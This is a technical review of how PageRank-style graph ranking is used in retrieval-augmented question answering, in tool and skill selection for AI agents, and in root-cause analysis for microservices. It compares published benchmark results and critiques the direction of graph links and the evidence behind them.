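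*Breaking the Static Graph* (Lau, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the question "Which university did Marie Curie's doctoral advisor attend?" The walk should go from Curie to her advisor, Gabriel Lippmann, and then to the École Normale Supérieure. Suppose Curie has 20 equal links and each of her neighbours has 10. At α = 0.5, the two-link walk through Lippmann gives the school 0.5 × 0.25/200, or 0.000625. If ten of her neighbours also link to "Nobel Prize", that node gets ten times as much from two-link walks, although the question is not about prizes.

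Such highly connected nodes are called hubs, and the longer a walk goes on without restarting, the more it tends to favour them. HippoRAG's rule of giving rare entities more restart weight helps a little. Dropping the rule lowered recall by 4 points on HotpotQA and by less than 2 on MuSiQue. *TERAG* (Xiao, Tsang and Bai, 2025) uses a similar rule in a cheaper system that extracts entities and topics but not how they are related. But these rules change only where the walk starts, so a walk that starts at a rare entity can still reach a hub one link later.

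Lau and colleagues' system, CatRAG, changes the links before running HippoRAG 2's walk. For up to five restart entities, a language model scores as many as 15 outgoing links from 0 to 10 for their usefulness in answering the question. CatRAG removes links that score 3 or below. It multiplies the weight of the others by 0.2 to 0.3 for scores of 4 to 6, by 2 to 3 for scores of 7 to 9, and by 5 for a score of 10. If Curie's links to Lippmann and to "Radioactivity" start out equal and score 8 and 5, the walk becomes ten times as likely to go to Lippmann as to "Radioactivity".

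CatRAG also strengthens links from restart entities to passages that contain one of the selected triples, and adds the question's named entities as weak restart nodes. The table compares CatRAG and HippoRAG 2 using the same language model and embeddings for both. HoVer is a set of claims that take three or four steps to check. "All passages found" is the percentage of questions for which every needed passage was in the top five.

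| Dataset | Recall@5, HippoRAG 2 | Recall@5, CatRAG | All passages found, HippoRAG 2 | All passages found, CatRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 61.4 | 64.9 | 30.5 | 34.6 |
| 2Wiki | 85.9 | 87.0 | 66.1 | 67.6 |
| HotpotQA | 87.1 | 89.5 | 75.5 | 80.4 |
| HoVer | 71.2 | 76.8 | 34.8 | 42.5 |

Answer scores rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points. On HoVer, the share of claims for which CatRAG both found every passage and gave the right verdict rose from 26.2% to 31.1%.

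Lau and colleagues credit these gains to weaker hubs, but their measurements only modestly support this. On 100 MuSiQue questions, the top 1% of nodes by total link weight held 45.7% of the score under HippoRAG 2 and still held 42.5% under CatRAG. Leaving out the language model's link scores lowered recall by only 1.4 to 1.8 points. On HoVer, leaving out the weak restart nodes lowered recall more, by 3.2 points. Scoring the links adds calls to a language model for each question, which makes retrieval slower and more expensive.

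ISO-RAG shows that a fixed graph can also be improved. For each passage, Zhang and colleagues compute the ratio between the size of its immediate neighbourhood and that of the ring of passages just beyond it, giving generic passages less weight. They then delete links between passages with very different ratios, such as a link from a specific fact to a generic hub. On 2Wiki, deleting 32% of the links raised recall from about 72% to 87%. Assigning the ratios at random produced no such gain. The system computes the ratios before it receives a question, so at least some of the drift seems to come from bad links that aren't needed for any question.

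### How much weight designers give the walk

Hubs are a particular problem in the memory of a conversational assistant. If the graph has nodes for people, the two speakers link to almost everything in the conversation. *GAAMA* (Paul, Sharma and Sareen, 2026) found that speakers in such a graph linked to as many as 336 nodes. The paper's system has no nodes for people and links messages and extracted facts through topics, each with at most 28 links.

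GAAMA restarts its walk at the 40 nodes most similar to the question, then ranks each node by

belief × (0.1 × PageRank + 1.0 × similarity).

Belief is a language model's confidence in a fact, and the system scales PageRank and similarity so that the highest value of each is 1. For two equally believed facts, the largest possible advantage in PageRank offsets a similarity gap of 0.1, so a fact with the top PageRank score and a similarity of 0.8 ties with a fact that has no PageRank score and a similarity of 0.9. Paul and colleagues explain that the graph should add to similarity without overriding it. They set the weight by hand, so it reflects how much they trust PageRank, and a different weight might work better.

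On 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, the full system scored 79.1%, compared with 77.8% when it ranked the same memory by similarity alone. The difference is statistically significant, but the similarity-only version also ignored belief, so PageRank may not account for all of the gain. The gain came mostly from questions about time, where the score rose by 3.2 points. The full system scored slightly lower on questions that required combining several facts (72.4% against 73.9%), which graph retrieval is supposed to help with, though that difference could be due to chance.

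The way GAAMA stores memories affected its score more than the PageRank walk did. Ordinary retrieval from the raw conversation scored 74.9%, and extracting facts and summaries added 2.9 points before any graph ranking. Replacing the facts and topics with triples about entities, while keeping PageRank, lowered the score to 76.1%. Paul and colleagues attribute most of this loss to missing context, since only 3.4% of the retrieved triples included a date, compared with 52.4% of the facts.

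### Relevance, PageRank and effect on the answer

A passage's relevance is how much it helps with the question. Human annotators judge this directly, and embedding similarity estimates it. The passage's effect on the answer is how the language model's output changes when the passage is missing from the prompt. Both differ from its PageRank score, and all three are different in the Erik Hort example. Nobody has measured the effects in that example, so the last column gives those one would expect from reading the passages.

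| Passage | Rank by embeddings | Rank by HippoRAG 2 | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Hort | 1 | 1 | Birthplace is lost |
| Horton Park, Minnesota | 2 | 2 | Little or none |
| Montebello, New York | Below 3 | 3 | County is lost |
| Hertfordshire | 3 | 4 | Little or none |

HippoRAG 2 succeeds here because the prompt includes the passage about Montebello. But it still ranks a passage about a park in Minnesota above the one that contains the answer, probably because the park's name resembles Hort's.

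Even a passage that annotators mark as necessary may have no effect on a model's answer. In the Alhandra example, the dataset lists both passages as support, but the first already gives his birthplace as "Vila Franca de Xira, Lisbon". A model could answer "Lisbon" without the second passage, or may have learned the answer in training. In the 2024 tests, GPT-3.5 scored 24.1 on MuSiQue with no passages and 26.4 with those from ColBERTv2. Much of its performance therefore did not depend on retrieval.

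To measure a passage's effect, one can remove it and have the model answer again. A more sensitive method keeps the original answer and checks how much less probable it becomes. The effect of passage i is then

log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except i).

This is the removal effect defined earlier, with log-probability as the outcome, and it has the same difficulty with duplicates.

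ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues published in 2024, reduces this difficulty by removing random subsets of the prompt's context. It splits the context into pieces, usually sentences, and records how probable the original answer remains after each removal. After a few dozen removals, it fits a linear model that predicts this probability, on a log-odds scale, from which pieces were present. Each piece's weight in the linear model is its estimated effect.

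The earlier example, in which an answer needs document Y and any one of three X documents, shows the difference. Suppose each document stays in the prompt with probability 1/2, and a working answer counts as 1. With Y present, the answer works 7/8 of the time, failing only when all three X's are missing. Without Y it never works, so Y's effect is 0.875. The answer works 1/2 of the time with a given X present and 3/8 of the time without it, so each X has an effect of 0.125 instead of zero.

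Later methods mainly reduce how often the model has to run. AttriBoT (2024) uses shortcuts such as reusing stored computations and testing groups of passages before individual ones. AT2 (2025) learns to predict the effect of removing a passage by using the model's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word.

These measurements could easily be compared with graph scores, but the published tests of HippoRAG, HippoRAG 2, CatRAG, GAAMA, ISO-RAG and PAGE-RAG do not report such a comparison. They check retrieved passages against annotations or grade the final answers. Better answers show that the passages were more useful as a set, but not whether the passage with the highest PageRank score had the largest effect. A fair test would also need to account for similarity, because when PageRank's restarts depend on similarity, its scores could predict effects well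 even if the links contributed nothing.

A passage can have a large effect by misleading the model. If a passage about Nolan leads a model to give his birthplace instead of Zimmer's, removing that passage would make the wrong answer much less probable. Removal also can't test passages that never reached the prompt. If the search had missed the Montebello passage, ContextCite could not have shown that it was needed.

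## Tools chosen from a dependency graph

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like look up an order or send an email. A tool catalogue lists the tools an agent can call and describes what each one does, the inputs it needs and the outputs it returns. Some catalogues are far too large to fit in one prompt, so the system has to pick a few tools for each request. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, trained agents in a simulated environment with 50,011 tools.

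Similarity search misses necessary tools, much as it misses necessary passages. In an example from *Tool Graph Retriever* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to change their email address. The agent has to validate the user's credentials and log in first, but the search finds only the update tool. Links between tools and their prerequisites offer a way to find the validation and login tools.

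### From a catalogue to a graph

*In-N-Out* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025) builds a dependency graph by linking two tools when an output of one can serve as an input to the other. For example, Amazon's login tool returns an access token that the tool for displaying an order needs, so the graph links them.

Few pairings of an output with an input qualify as links. One of the two collections covers nine simulated apps and has about 1.9 million possible pairings. Automatic filters cut these to 48,757, and two experienced software developers judged those that remained. They asked whether the output could fill the input, and whether anyone would realistically use it that way. For example, a search of the user's friends could supply an email address to a password-reset tool, but this pairing fails the second test because the tool needs the user's own address. The developers ended up with 15,623 strong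 links and 17,231 weak ones, which work only sometimes, such as when a note contains an email address. They had initially disagreed about 19% of the pairs.

Language models are worse at classifying dependencies. According to *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026), models that read only the documentation classified those in Lee and colleagues' data with 42% to 70% accuracy. But 50,011 tools are too many to label by hand, so Yue and colleagues had several models vote on each pair. Their graph has 147,503 links, of which only 29% are strict requirements. About a third of the tools have no links at all, so a walk can't reach them from any other tool.

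### Which way the score flows

Lee and colleagues draw links from the supplier of data to its user, as many papers on tools do. Gao and colleagues draw them from the dependent tool to its supplier, like the links between software packages. Reversing the links changes which items rank highest, as it does for the functions of the Linux kernel.

Consider a shop with four tools. Login supplies an access token to ShowOrder, UpdateEmail and CancelOrder, and ShowOrder also supplies an order number to CancelOrder. With α = 0.85, uniform restarts, and end nodes linked to every tool, the scores are:

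| Tool | Links from supplier to user | Links from user to supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 0.168 | 0.504 |
| ShowOrder | 0.216 | 0.206 |
| UpdateEmail | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| CancelOrder | 0.400 | 0.145 |

CancelOrder ranks first when links run from supplier to user, because it depends on the most other tools, while Login ranks first when links run from user to supplier, because every other tool depends on it. The second column is therefore the better guide to which tool's failure would do the most damage. *Course-Prerequisite Networks for Analyzing and Understanding Academic Curricula* (2022) uses the same direction for courses at Caltech. It adapts PageRank so that courses pass score back to their prerequisites, which moves introductory courses up the ranking.

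### EarthAgent's importance scores

The wrong direction can go unnoticed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, present EarthAgent, a system of agents that plans the analysis of satellite images, and a benchmark of 1,244 planning tasks. One of the benchmark's measures counts the edits needed to turn an agent's list of tools into a reference list. Adding or omitting an important tool costs more, according to the formula

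cost = 1 + (out-degree + PageRank)/2.

Out-degree here is the number of tools that a tool directly supplies, divided by the highest such number in the graph. These are some of the published scores:

| Tool | Out-degree | PageRank | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop_Image | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.504 |
| Classify_Land_Cover | 0.921 | 0.004 | 1.463 |
| Generate_Analysis_Reports | 0.111 | 0.273 | 1.192 |
| Download_Satellite_Imagery | 0.365 | 0.016 | 1.191 |
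| Format_Data | 0.048 | 0.210 | 1.129 |

In Li and colleagues' graph, links run from each prerequisite to the tool that uses it, so PageRank favors tools that rely on others. The two top-ranked tools, which write reports and format data, come at the end of many workflows. Li and colleagues describe PageRank as favoring tools that other important tools rely on, which would be true if the links were reversed.

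The mistake has a limited effect because PageRank contributes little to the cost. The PageRank scores sum to 1 across more than 100 tools, whereas each tool's out-degree can be as high as 1. PageRank adds no more than 0.024 for any tool except the report and formatting tools.

The importance analysis does not check the scores against the effect of removing a tool, and the benchmark could not have supplied that test because it grades plans without running them. The analysis also does not compare the scores with the benchmark's other measure of importance, the "key tools" that a language model picks out for each task. The paper's examples give some reason to doubt the scores. In one set of five sample tasks, every reference plan starts by downloading satellite images and only one crops an image. There is nothing to analyse without the images, yet the penalty for omitting the download is 1.191,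 lower than the 1.504 for omitting the crop.

### A test of direction

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested link direction in *Graph-of-Skills*. A skill is a package of instructions and code for a particular procedure. Their graph links skills that supply something to skills that use it, and also links skills that are similar, are alternatives to each other or belong to a common workflow. Personalised PageRank restarts at the skills that best match the request, and the agent receives at most eight skills. In the full system, the walk can follow links in both directions, with the most weight on steps from a skill back to its prerequisites.

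On a benchmark of technical tasks with a library of 1,000 skills, GPT-5.2 Codex earned an average reward of 34.4% with the full system and 29.3% without the walk. When the walk could go only from a skill to the skills that use it, the reward fell to 25.3%. This forward walk gives score to skills that use the one already found, and these take up places that should have gone to its prerequisites.

Liu and colleagues then compared the walks using 200 skills and 87 requests, with everything else held fixed. They measured the share of the needed skills in the library that each method found.

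| Method | Needed skills found |
|---|---|
| Walk in both directions | 57.5% |
| No graph | 54.2% |
| Direct prerequisites only | 54.2% |
| Forward walk only | 49.0% |

The full walk beat the forward walk by 8.5 points (95% interval 4.4 to 13.2) but beat having no graph by only 3.3 points (0.4 to 6.6), so walking the graph in the wrong direction was worse than having no graph. The gain over no graph also depended on links that a language model had approved. With only the links from matching inputs and outputs, the full walk found 53.8%, no better than ignoring the graph.

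### Testing the links before the walk

A graph can also mislead because some of its links are wrong. *CaSKG* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check proposed links before the walk uses them. From the descriptions of two skills, the model predicts what would happen if the supplying skill were missing, if an unrelated skill replaced it, or if the order were reversed. Links that pass keep their full weight, doubtful links get less, and links that fail are removed. The check doesn't run the skills, so it doesn't measure the actual effects of these changes.

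The tested graph beat Graph-of-Skills with all six language models on both benchmarks. Average success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 80.0% to 86.8%. An untested graph can hurt performance. GPT-5.6-Luna completed 102 of the 140 tasks when it could see the whole library, 85 with skills from Graph-of-Skills, and 106 with skills from the tested graph.

These results complicate the finding about direction because *CaSKG*'s walk, according to its published formula, goes only from supplier to user, the direction that did worst for Graph-of-Skills. It may work because its links also connect skills to later steps, such as checking a result, which a forward walk can find. A walk in both directions might do better.

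### One graph and several rankings

*ToolGraph as a Q-Function* goes further and runs the tools. For a pair of tools, a language model writes a test query. The system runs the query with both tools and again without the supplier, and a model judges how much the supplier contributed. The resulting link reflects something close to a removal effect, though for an invented query. Most links come from these tests, and the rest only from matching outputs to inputs. As usual, links run from supplier to user.

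The experiment then compares several ways of using the same graph. Three models of very different sizes acted as planners, choosing which tools to call: Ministral 3 8B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V3.2 685B. They attempted 214 tasks from ToolComp, whose questions require several tools, and 100 from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The planner could always see the full catalogue. The ranking methods added advice to its prompt, based on the top eight entries in a ranking:

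- Similarity ranking compares the request with each tool's description.
- Personalised PageRank ranks tools by a walk on the graph that depends on the request.
- The planning score estimates whether an action will lead to a tool that can fulfil the request.
- The learned planning score comes from a neural network trained to imitate the planning score.
- The language-model score comes from Gemma 4 31B, which reads the conversation, the proposed call, evidence from the graph and the planning score, then rates the call from 0 to 10.

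The table gives average success rates across the three planners. It also includes Reflexion, in which the planner can revise its work once after written feedback that does not use the graph.

| Method | ToolComp | τ²-Bench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added ranking | 67.5% | 59.7% | 63.6% |
| Reflexion | 64.3% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Similarity ranking | 65.8% | 56.0% | 60.9% |
| Personalised PageRank | 66.1% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
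| Planning score | 67.0% | 52.9% | 59.9% |
| Learned planning score | 65.2% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Language-model score | 73.2% | 68.7% | 71.0% |

Similarity ranking lowered success, probably because the extra text interfered with planning and added no new tools. PageRank recovered most of the loss and beat similarity ranking in five of the six combinations of planner and benchmark. This suggests the graph contains useful information, but the planners still did slightly better without either ranking.

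The planning score treats the agent's situation as the set of data it holds, such as an access token or an order number. A situation is worth 1 if the agent can call the tool that fulfils the request, and −1 if it can't call anything. Otherwise, an action's value is

0.95 × [p × (value if the action succeeds) + (1 − p) × (current value)],

where p is the confidence of the strongest link into the tool. In the shop example, suppose the agent is logged in and needs only an order number to call CancelOrder. If p is 0.9 for ShowOrder, its value V satisfies V = 0.95 × (0.9 + 0.1V), so V is about 0.945. The published method then lowers this a little if the links are weak.

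Both this calculation and PageRank ignore the arguments the agent passes to a tool. If a customer has two orders and wants to cancel the newer one, calling CancelOrder with the older order's number is a serious mistake, but it gets the same score as the correct call because both use the same tool. The language model can use the conversation to identify which order the customer meant.

PageRank has the same limitation, so that limitation does not explain why the planning scores did worse. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function* attributes the gap to the planning calculation's bias towards actions that make many other tools available, whether or not the request needs those tools.

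### How far to trust the comparison

The results come from one run of each combination and have no confidence intervals. A success rate from 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4 to 5 points, and repeated runs of one configuration differed by up to 2.5 points for a single planner. PageRank's lead of 1.8 points over similarity ranking could easily be noise. The language-model score's lead over PageRank is much more convincing because it averaged 8.3 points and appeared in all six combinations.

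Part of that lead may come from Gemma being a stronger model than the planner it advised. The small Ministral model had the largest gain over PageRank, 16 points on τ²-Bench. But when Gemma advised itself, it still gained 5.6 and 6.5 points, and the much larger DeepSeek model gained 8.5 and 6.0. A stronger adviser therefore can't explain the whole lead, though the extra computation might explain some of it.

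The graph's contribution to the 71.0% is less clear, because the experiment didn't test a language model rating the calls without evidence from the graph. A related test on τ²-Bench cut the average number of links shown to the language model from about 160 to 7, and success fell by only 1.4 points. The prompt normally includes the planning score too, so cutting links doesn't remove the graph's influence entirely. Still, reading the conversation probably mattered more than reading the graph.

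PageRank also had little chance to help in catalogues this small. ToolComp has only 11 tools, so a list of eight leaves out three. The airline catalogue has 14 tools with seven links among them. PageRank might be more useful in a catalogue of thousands, where the planner can't see every tool. The paper does not report which direction its walk follows the links. If it goes from supplier to user, the Graph-of-Skills results suggest that reversing it could help.

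### A tool in a catalogue and a call in a run

A catalogue ranking with uniform restarts gives each tool one score for all requests. In the shop example, Login has the highest score when links run from each tool to the tools it depends on, and it would be the worst tool to lose. But if the customer is already logged in, calling Login again changes nothing. Personalised PageRank adjusts the scores to the request, but a tool's score then stays the same however many times the agent calls it.

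Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, measures a tool's importance for one request by rerunning the agent with different subsets of tools. The tool's score is its Shapley value, based on how closely each new answer resembles the original. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered this resemblance by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. The test is partly circular because single-tool removals also go into the scores. A tool that caused a wrong answer could also score highly, since the method measures resemblance to the original answer rather than correctness. Horovicz notes that an agent may often call a tool that contributes little, and that the method ignores the order of calls when assigning credit.

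Measuring the importance of a single tool call requires changing that call while keeping the earlier part of the run fixed. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, estimates the effect of removing the call, which is positive if the call turns a wrong answer into a right one and negative if it does the reverse. The estimate includes the effect of any reasoning the call prompts, since that reasoning would not have happened otherwise. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) starts from a completed run, either has the agent choose one step again or forces a particular choice, and compares the result with the original.

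A graph can also represent each call separately. For each task, Yue and colleagues' agents make a small graph in which each node is a planned call and a link means that one call needs another's result. Ranking the steps in a completed run requires this kind of graph, because two calls to the same tool can have very different effects. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the wrong order, notices the mistake, looks up the right one and cancels it. Both lookups use ShowOrder, but only the second gives the agent the number it needs to cancel the order, so removing the first would not change the outcome.

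## Faulty services and faulty agent steps

Many companies build their websites and apps from microservices, which are small programs that call one another over a network. Sock Shop, a mock online shop that researchers use for experiments, has separate services for its catalogue, shopping carts, orders and payments. When one service slows down, the services that call it have to wait, so one fault can set off alarms across the system. Root-cause analysis is the search for the service that failed first.

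Researchers have used random walks to find faulty services since at least 2013. Unlike most rankings of web pages or papers, these rankings can be checked against a right answer, because a researcher can break one service on purpose and see whether the method identifies it.

### Following the symptoms back

Xin, Chen and Zhao (2022), in *CausalRCA*, present a typical method:

1. Monitoring tools record measurements such as each service's response time and memory use every five seconds.
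2. A neural network learns a DAG from the measurements. A link from one measurement to another means that a change in the first causes a change in the second. The link's weight estimates the size of that change and can be negative.
3. The method reverses every link, so that links run from effect to cause, and takes the absolute value of every weight.
4. It scales the weights leaving each node to sum to 1 and runs PageRank with α = 0.85 and uniform restarts.
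5. The measurement with the highest score is the main suspect.

Reversing the links lets score flow from symptoms back towards causes, and absolute values suit a search for anything that affects response time. But scaling the weights discards the size of the effects, as it usually does. If the network contains only one possible cause for a slow response, that cause receives all the score passed on, even if the link's weight is 0.01.

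Suppose a shop's front end calls an orders service and a catalogue service, and both use one database. When the database slows down, it slows both services, which then slow the front end. The links are reversed to point from effect to cause and weighted equally. The database then has no outgoing links, so it is linked to every node. PageRank correctly ranks the database first, with a score of 0.47, compared with 0.20 for each service and 0.14 for the front end. However, the scores depend only on the shape of the graph. If the orders service had been at fault but the data had produced the same links, the database would still have ranked first.

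Xin and colleagues tested CausalRCA on Sock Shop. They overloaded the processor, leaked memory or delayed network traffic in one service at a time, for five minutes each. Using response times alone, CausalRCA ranked the faulty service first in 20% of cases and in the top three in 57%. If the candidates were Sock Shop's seven main services, a random ranking would have put the faulty service first in 14% of cases and in the top three in 43%.

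The usual summary of such results is Avg@5, which averages the shares of cases with the true cause in the top one, top two and so on up to the top five. A method that always ranks the cause first scores 1, and one that always ranks it third scores 0.6. CausalRCA scored 0.58, compared with 0.51 for the best of three competing methods. All three also ranked with PageRank but built their graphs differently, so the comparison suggests that CausalRCA has a better graph, but doesn't show whether PageRank is a good way to use that graph.

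### When a symptom outranks its cause

Wrong link directions are the simplest way for a symptom to rank first. If every inferred link in the shop example points backwards, the front end scores 0.47 and the database 0.14. Every path then leads to the front end, a symptom, so it collects score from all of them. The effect could be much stronger in a real system with dozens of services behind one front end.

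Some methods also use how abnormal each service looks, but a service showing symptoms can look more abnormal than the one causing them. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) considers a service that calls a slow backend k times for each request, so the caller's delay is k times the backend's. Even when each delay is divided by that service's normal variation, the caller looks √k times as abnormal as the backend, if the normal variation is independent from call to call. A service that makes nine calls would therefore look three times as abnormal as the backend slowing it down. Retries can have a similar effect, because a caller adds its own waiting time and errors to the original delay.

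### Simple rules against inferred graphs

Inferring link directions from measurements is hard. In *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024) tested nine methods on synthetic data with known causes. They scored each inferred graph by F1, which combines the share of inferred links that are real with the share of real links found. The best score was 0.54 on networks of 10 nodes and 0.38 on networks of 50. Scores were higher when direction didn't count. On one set of small networks, the widely used PC algorithm scored 0.65 when direction was ignored and 0.49 when it had to be right.

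Pham and colleagues then compared 21 methods for finding the faulty service, many of which ran PageRank or a plain random walk on an inferred graph. They also included a method that picked services at random, which they believed nobody had done before. The table shows Avg@5 for some of the methods, averaged over five kinds of fault. NSigma and BARO use no graph. NSigma ranks services by how many standard deviations their measurements moved after the failure, and BARO does much the same with medians and quartiles.

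| Method | Online Boutique (12 services) | Sock Shop (15) | Train Ticket (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| PC graph, PageRank | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| PC graph, random walk | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| CausalRCA | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| NSigma | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| BARO | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

PageRank did barely better than chance on the PC algorithm's graph, and no better on most of the other inferred graphs. CausalRCA also ranks with PageRank but scored much higher on the two small shops, which suggests that the main weakness of the other methods was their inferred links. But even CausalRCA scored below both simple rules on all three systems, and far below them on the largest.

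Simple rules have weaknesses too. NSigma depends on an accurate start time for the failure. When Pham and colleagues gave it a time 60 seconds too late, its score on Train Ticket fell from 0.79 to 0.05, probably because it treated a minute of data from the failure as normal. BARO scored 0.82 with the same late time.

In his 2026 paper, Pham separates causes from symptoms without a graph. His method adds up how abnormal a service is externally, such as in response time, and internally, such as in memory use. A service that is only waiting for another should be slow without using unusual amounts of memory. On 735 failures, the method ranked the faulty service first 68% of the time, averaged over 11 kinds of fault, and took 8 milliseconds per failure. That is about a fifth better than the best of twelve other methods. In about a third of the cases, other services also showed internal symptoms,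 so the distinction isn't perfect.

### Does access to neighbours help?

Comparing whole methods leaves some doubt about whether the graph helps, because the methods differ in many other ways. Buljić (2026), in *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, isolated the graph's contribution on RCAEval, a benchmark built from the same three systems. He trained three models with the same procedure: a graph neural network, which learns how to combine each service's measurements with those of its neighbours; the same network without the neighbours; and a simpler flat model that also processed each service separately.

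The table shows Avg@5 on 375 failures. In the last column, the models had to diagnose a system they had not seen in training.

| Method | Familiar systems | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.137 | 0.146 |
| Names of previously faulty services only | 0.488 | 0.192 |
| Largest deviation from normal | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| Flat model | 0.864 | 0.671 |
| Graph model without neighbours | 0.862 | 0.512 |
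| Graph model | 0.867 | 0.613 |

On familiar systems, the graph model led the flat one by 0.003, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.844). On new systems, it did worse than the flat model, and a simple deviation rule beat both. A graph neural network is more flexible than PageRank because it can learn how much a node's neighbours matter. If it gains nothing from them, a fixed rule such as PageRank seems unlikely to gain much from the same links.

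The second row of the table shows a problem with the benchmark. All its faults occur in five services per system, so a method that memorises those five names ranks the faulty service in its top five in 99.7% of cases without using any measurements. This may have inflated the trained models' scores. It can't explain the success of NSigma, BARO or the deviation rule, because none of them learns from earlier failures.

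These rules depend on someone choosing sensible measurements. BARO scored only 0.28 on Train Ticket when Buljić ran it on raw data with more than 1,200 columns, where a spike in any column could push a service up the list. His own deviation rule, which reduced each service to four types of measurement, scored 0.63.

Buljić inferred the links in this test from correlations, so a poor graph might explain the result. He therefore ran another test on 90 Sock Shop failures for which the data recorded which services shared a machine. With all the measurements available, every model ranked the faulty service first at least 96% of the time, so a graph could add little. He then hid all of the faulty service's measurements, which should have made its neighbours most useful. The model that ignored neighbours found the fault 10% of the time, compared with 6% for the model using inferred links and 0%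 for the one using recorded links. These last figures are averages with no error bars, so the order of the three models may not mean much.

### A modified walk on recorded calls

Graph methods look better in *eIRWR* (Khan and Farea, 2026). Its three graphs come from records of which services call which at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, so there is no need to infer the links. Each graph has between 11,966 and 24,368 services.

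In each simulated failure, one service has a fault of strength 1. Each service that calls it receives 0.6 times that strength, multiplied by the share of its calls that go to the faulty service, and the fault spreads from caller to caller in the same way for up to five links. The simulation sets the faulty service's own anomaly score separately, at a value called its visibility, and then adds noise to every service. At a visibility of zero, the faulty service usually looks healthy while the services that depend on it do not.

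One of the incidents has the same shape as the shop example. Service A calls B and C, and both call D, which is at fault. B has the highest anomaly score of all 11,966 services, and D's is 0.82 times as high. A standard method, which Khan and Farea call personalised PageRank, computes

score = 0.15 × own anomaly + 0.85 × average score of the services it calls,

with the average weighted by number of calls. If B's anomaly is 1, D scores 0.15 × 0.82, or about 0.12, because it calls nothing. B sends 62% of its calls to D, so it scores at least 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.62 × 0.12, or about 0.21. B gets credit for its own symptoms and for D's as well. On the full graph, D came 86th.

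This is the same formula as in the opinion-averaging model, so score passes from a service to its callers. In ordinary personalised PageRank, score passes from callers to the services they call. Khan and Farea tried that direction too, and it did even worse, because score collected in services at the bottom of the call graph whether or not they were faulty.

Their own method, eIRWR, keeps the averaging formula and makes three main changes:

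- It raises anomaly scores to a power of up to 2 before using them as restarts, so a score ten times as high can count up to 100 times as much.
- It adds links from highly abnormal services to themselves, so that they keep more of their own score.
- It adds links from services back to their callers, so that a faulty service also gains from the symptoms it causes.

With these changes, D came first. The next table gives the mean reciprocal rank over 200 simulated failures on each of the three graphs. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the true cause, so ranks of 1, 2 and 4 would give 0.58. The tuned version of personalised PageRank restarts with probability 0.235 instead of 0.15.

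| Visibility of the cause | Personalised PageRank | Tuned version | eIRWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

At a visibility of 0.3, eIRWR scored about four times as high as the tuned version. Out of thousands of candidates, it ranked the true cause in its top five 95% of the time.

But Khan and Farea report no accuracy for restart probabilities above 0.235, which they chose because it exactly reproduces an earlier method. At a restart probability of 1, the ranking would depend only on each service's own anomalies and not on the graph. A small increase towards 1 tripled the score at a visibility of 0.3, so a larger increase might have helped more.

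They compared only methods that use the graph, so they did not test ranking by anomaly score alone, which could be a strong competitor in this simulation. At a visibility of 0.3, ignoring noise, a direct caller usually has to send more than half its calls to the faulty service to get a higher anomaly score than that service, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. At a visibility of 0.5, it has to send more than five sixths of its calls there.

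Removing the changes one at a time also showed that the most valuable change was adding self-links, which let an abnormal service keep its own score. On the smallest graph, at a visibility of 0.3, the full method scored 0.79. It scored 0.54 without the self-links and 0.76 without the sharpened restarts. It scored higher, at 0.87, without the links back to callers, although these links helped when the cause was harder to see.

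### Why the results differ

The quality of the links accounts for much of the difference. Pham and colleagues ran PageRank on inferred graphs with many wrong links. In Khan and Farea's simulation, faults spread along exactly the links that eIRWR then uses, so the links can't be wrong. Real failures also spread in ways a call graph doesn't show, such as when two services compete for the same machine.

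Results also depend on how visible the fault is. An overloaded processor or a memory leak usually shows up in the faulty service's own measurements, so in the small test systems a simple rule can find it and data from its neighbours adds little. Khan and Farea give each service a single anomaly score and can make the faulty one hard to see. When the cause is completely hidden, eIRWR mostly fails too. Detailed records of individual requests may help more then. One method that uses them reached about 0.9 at zero visibility, but the simulation had labelled each request as passed or failed directly from the injected fault, which made the task much easier.

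Inferred links get less accurate as the number of nodes grows, but recorded calls are as accurate for 20,000 services as for 20. At a visibility of 0.3, eIRWR's score stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 on all three graphs. So a recorded call graph may well be worth using in a very large system, even though inferred graphs were not worth using in small ones.

Only real failures with known causes could settle this, and Khan and Farea had none. They ran the methods on three minutes of real response times from Alibaba, but the causes were not known, so the results don't show that eIRWR is better.

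Engineers can also use centrality to choose where to measure next, which doesn't require it to identify the cause. Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases*, did this for a climate model with about 1.5 million lines of code. They removed code that could not have affected the faulty output, drew a graph of how the remaining variables feed into one another, and divided it into clusters. They then used eigenvector centrality to choose which variables in each cluster to check while the model ran. If a checked variable differs from its normal values, the search narrows to the code around it. A poor ranking slows the search, but engineers still locate the fault from the measured values.

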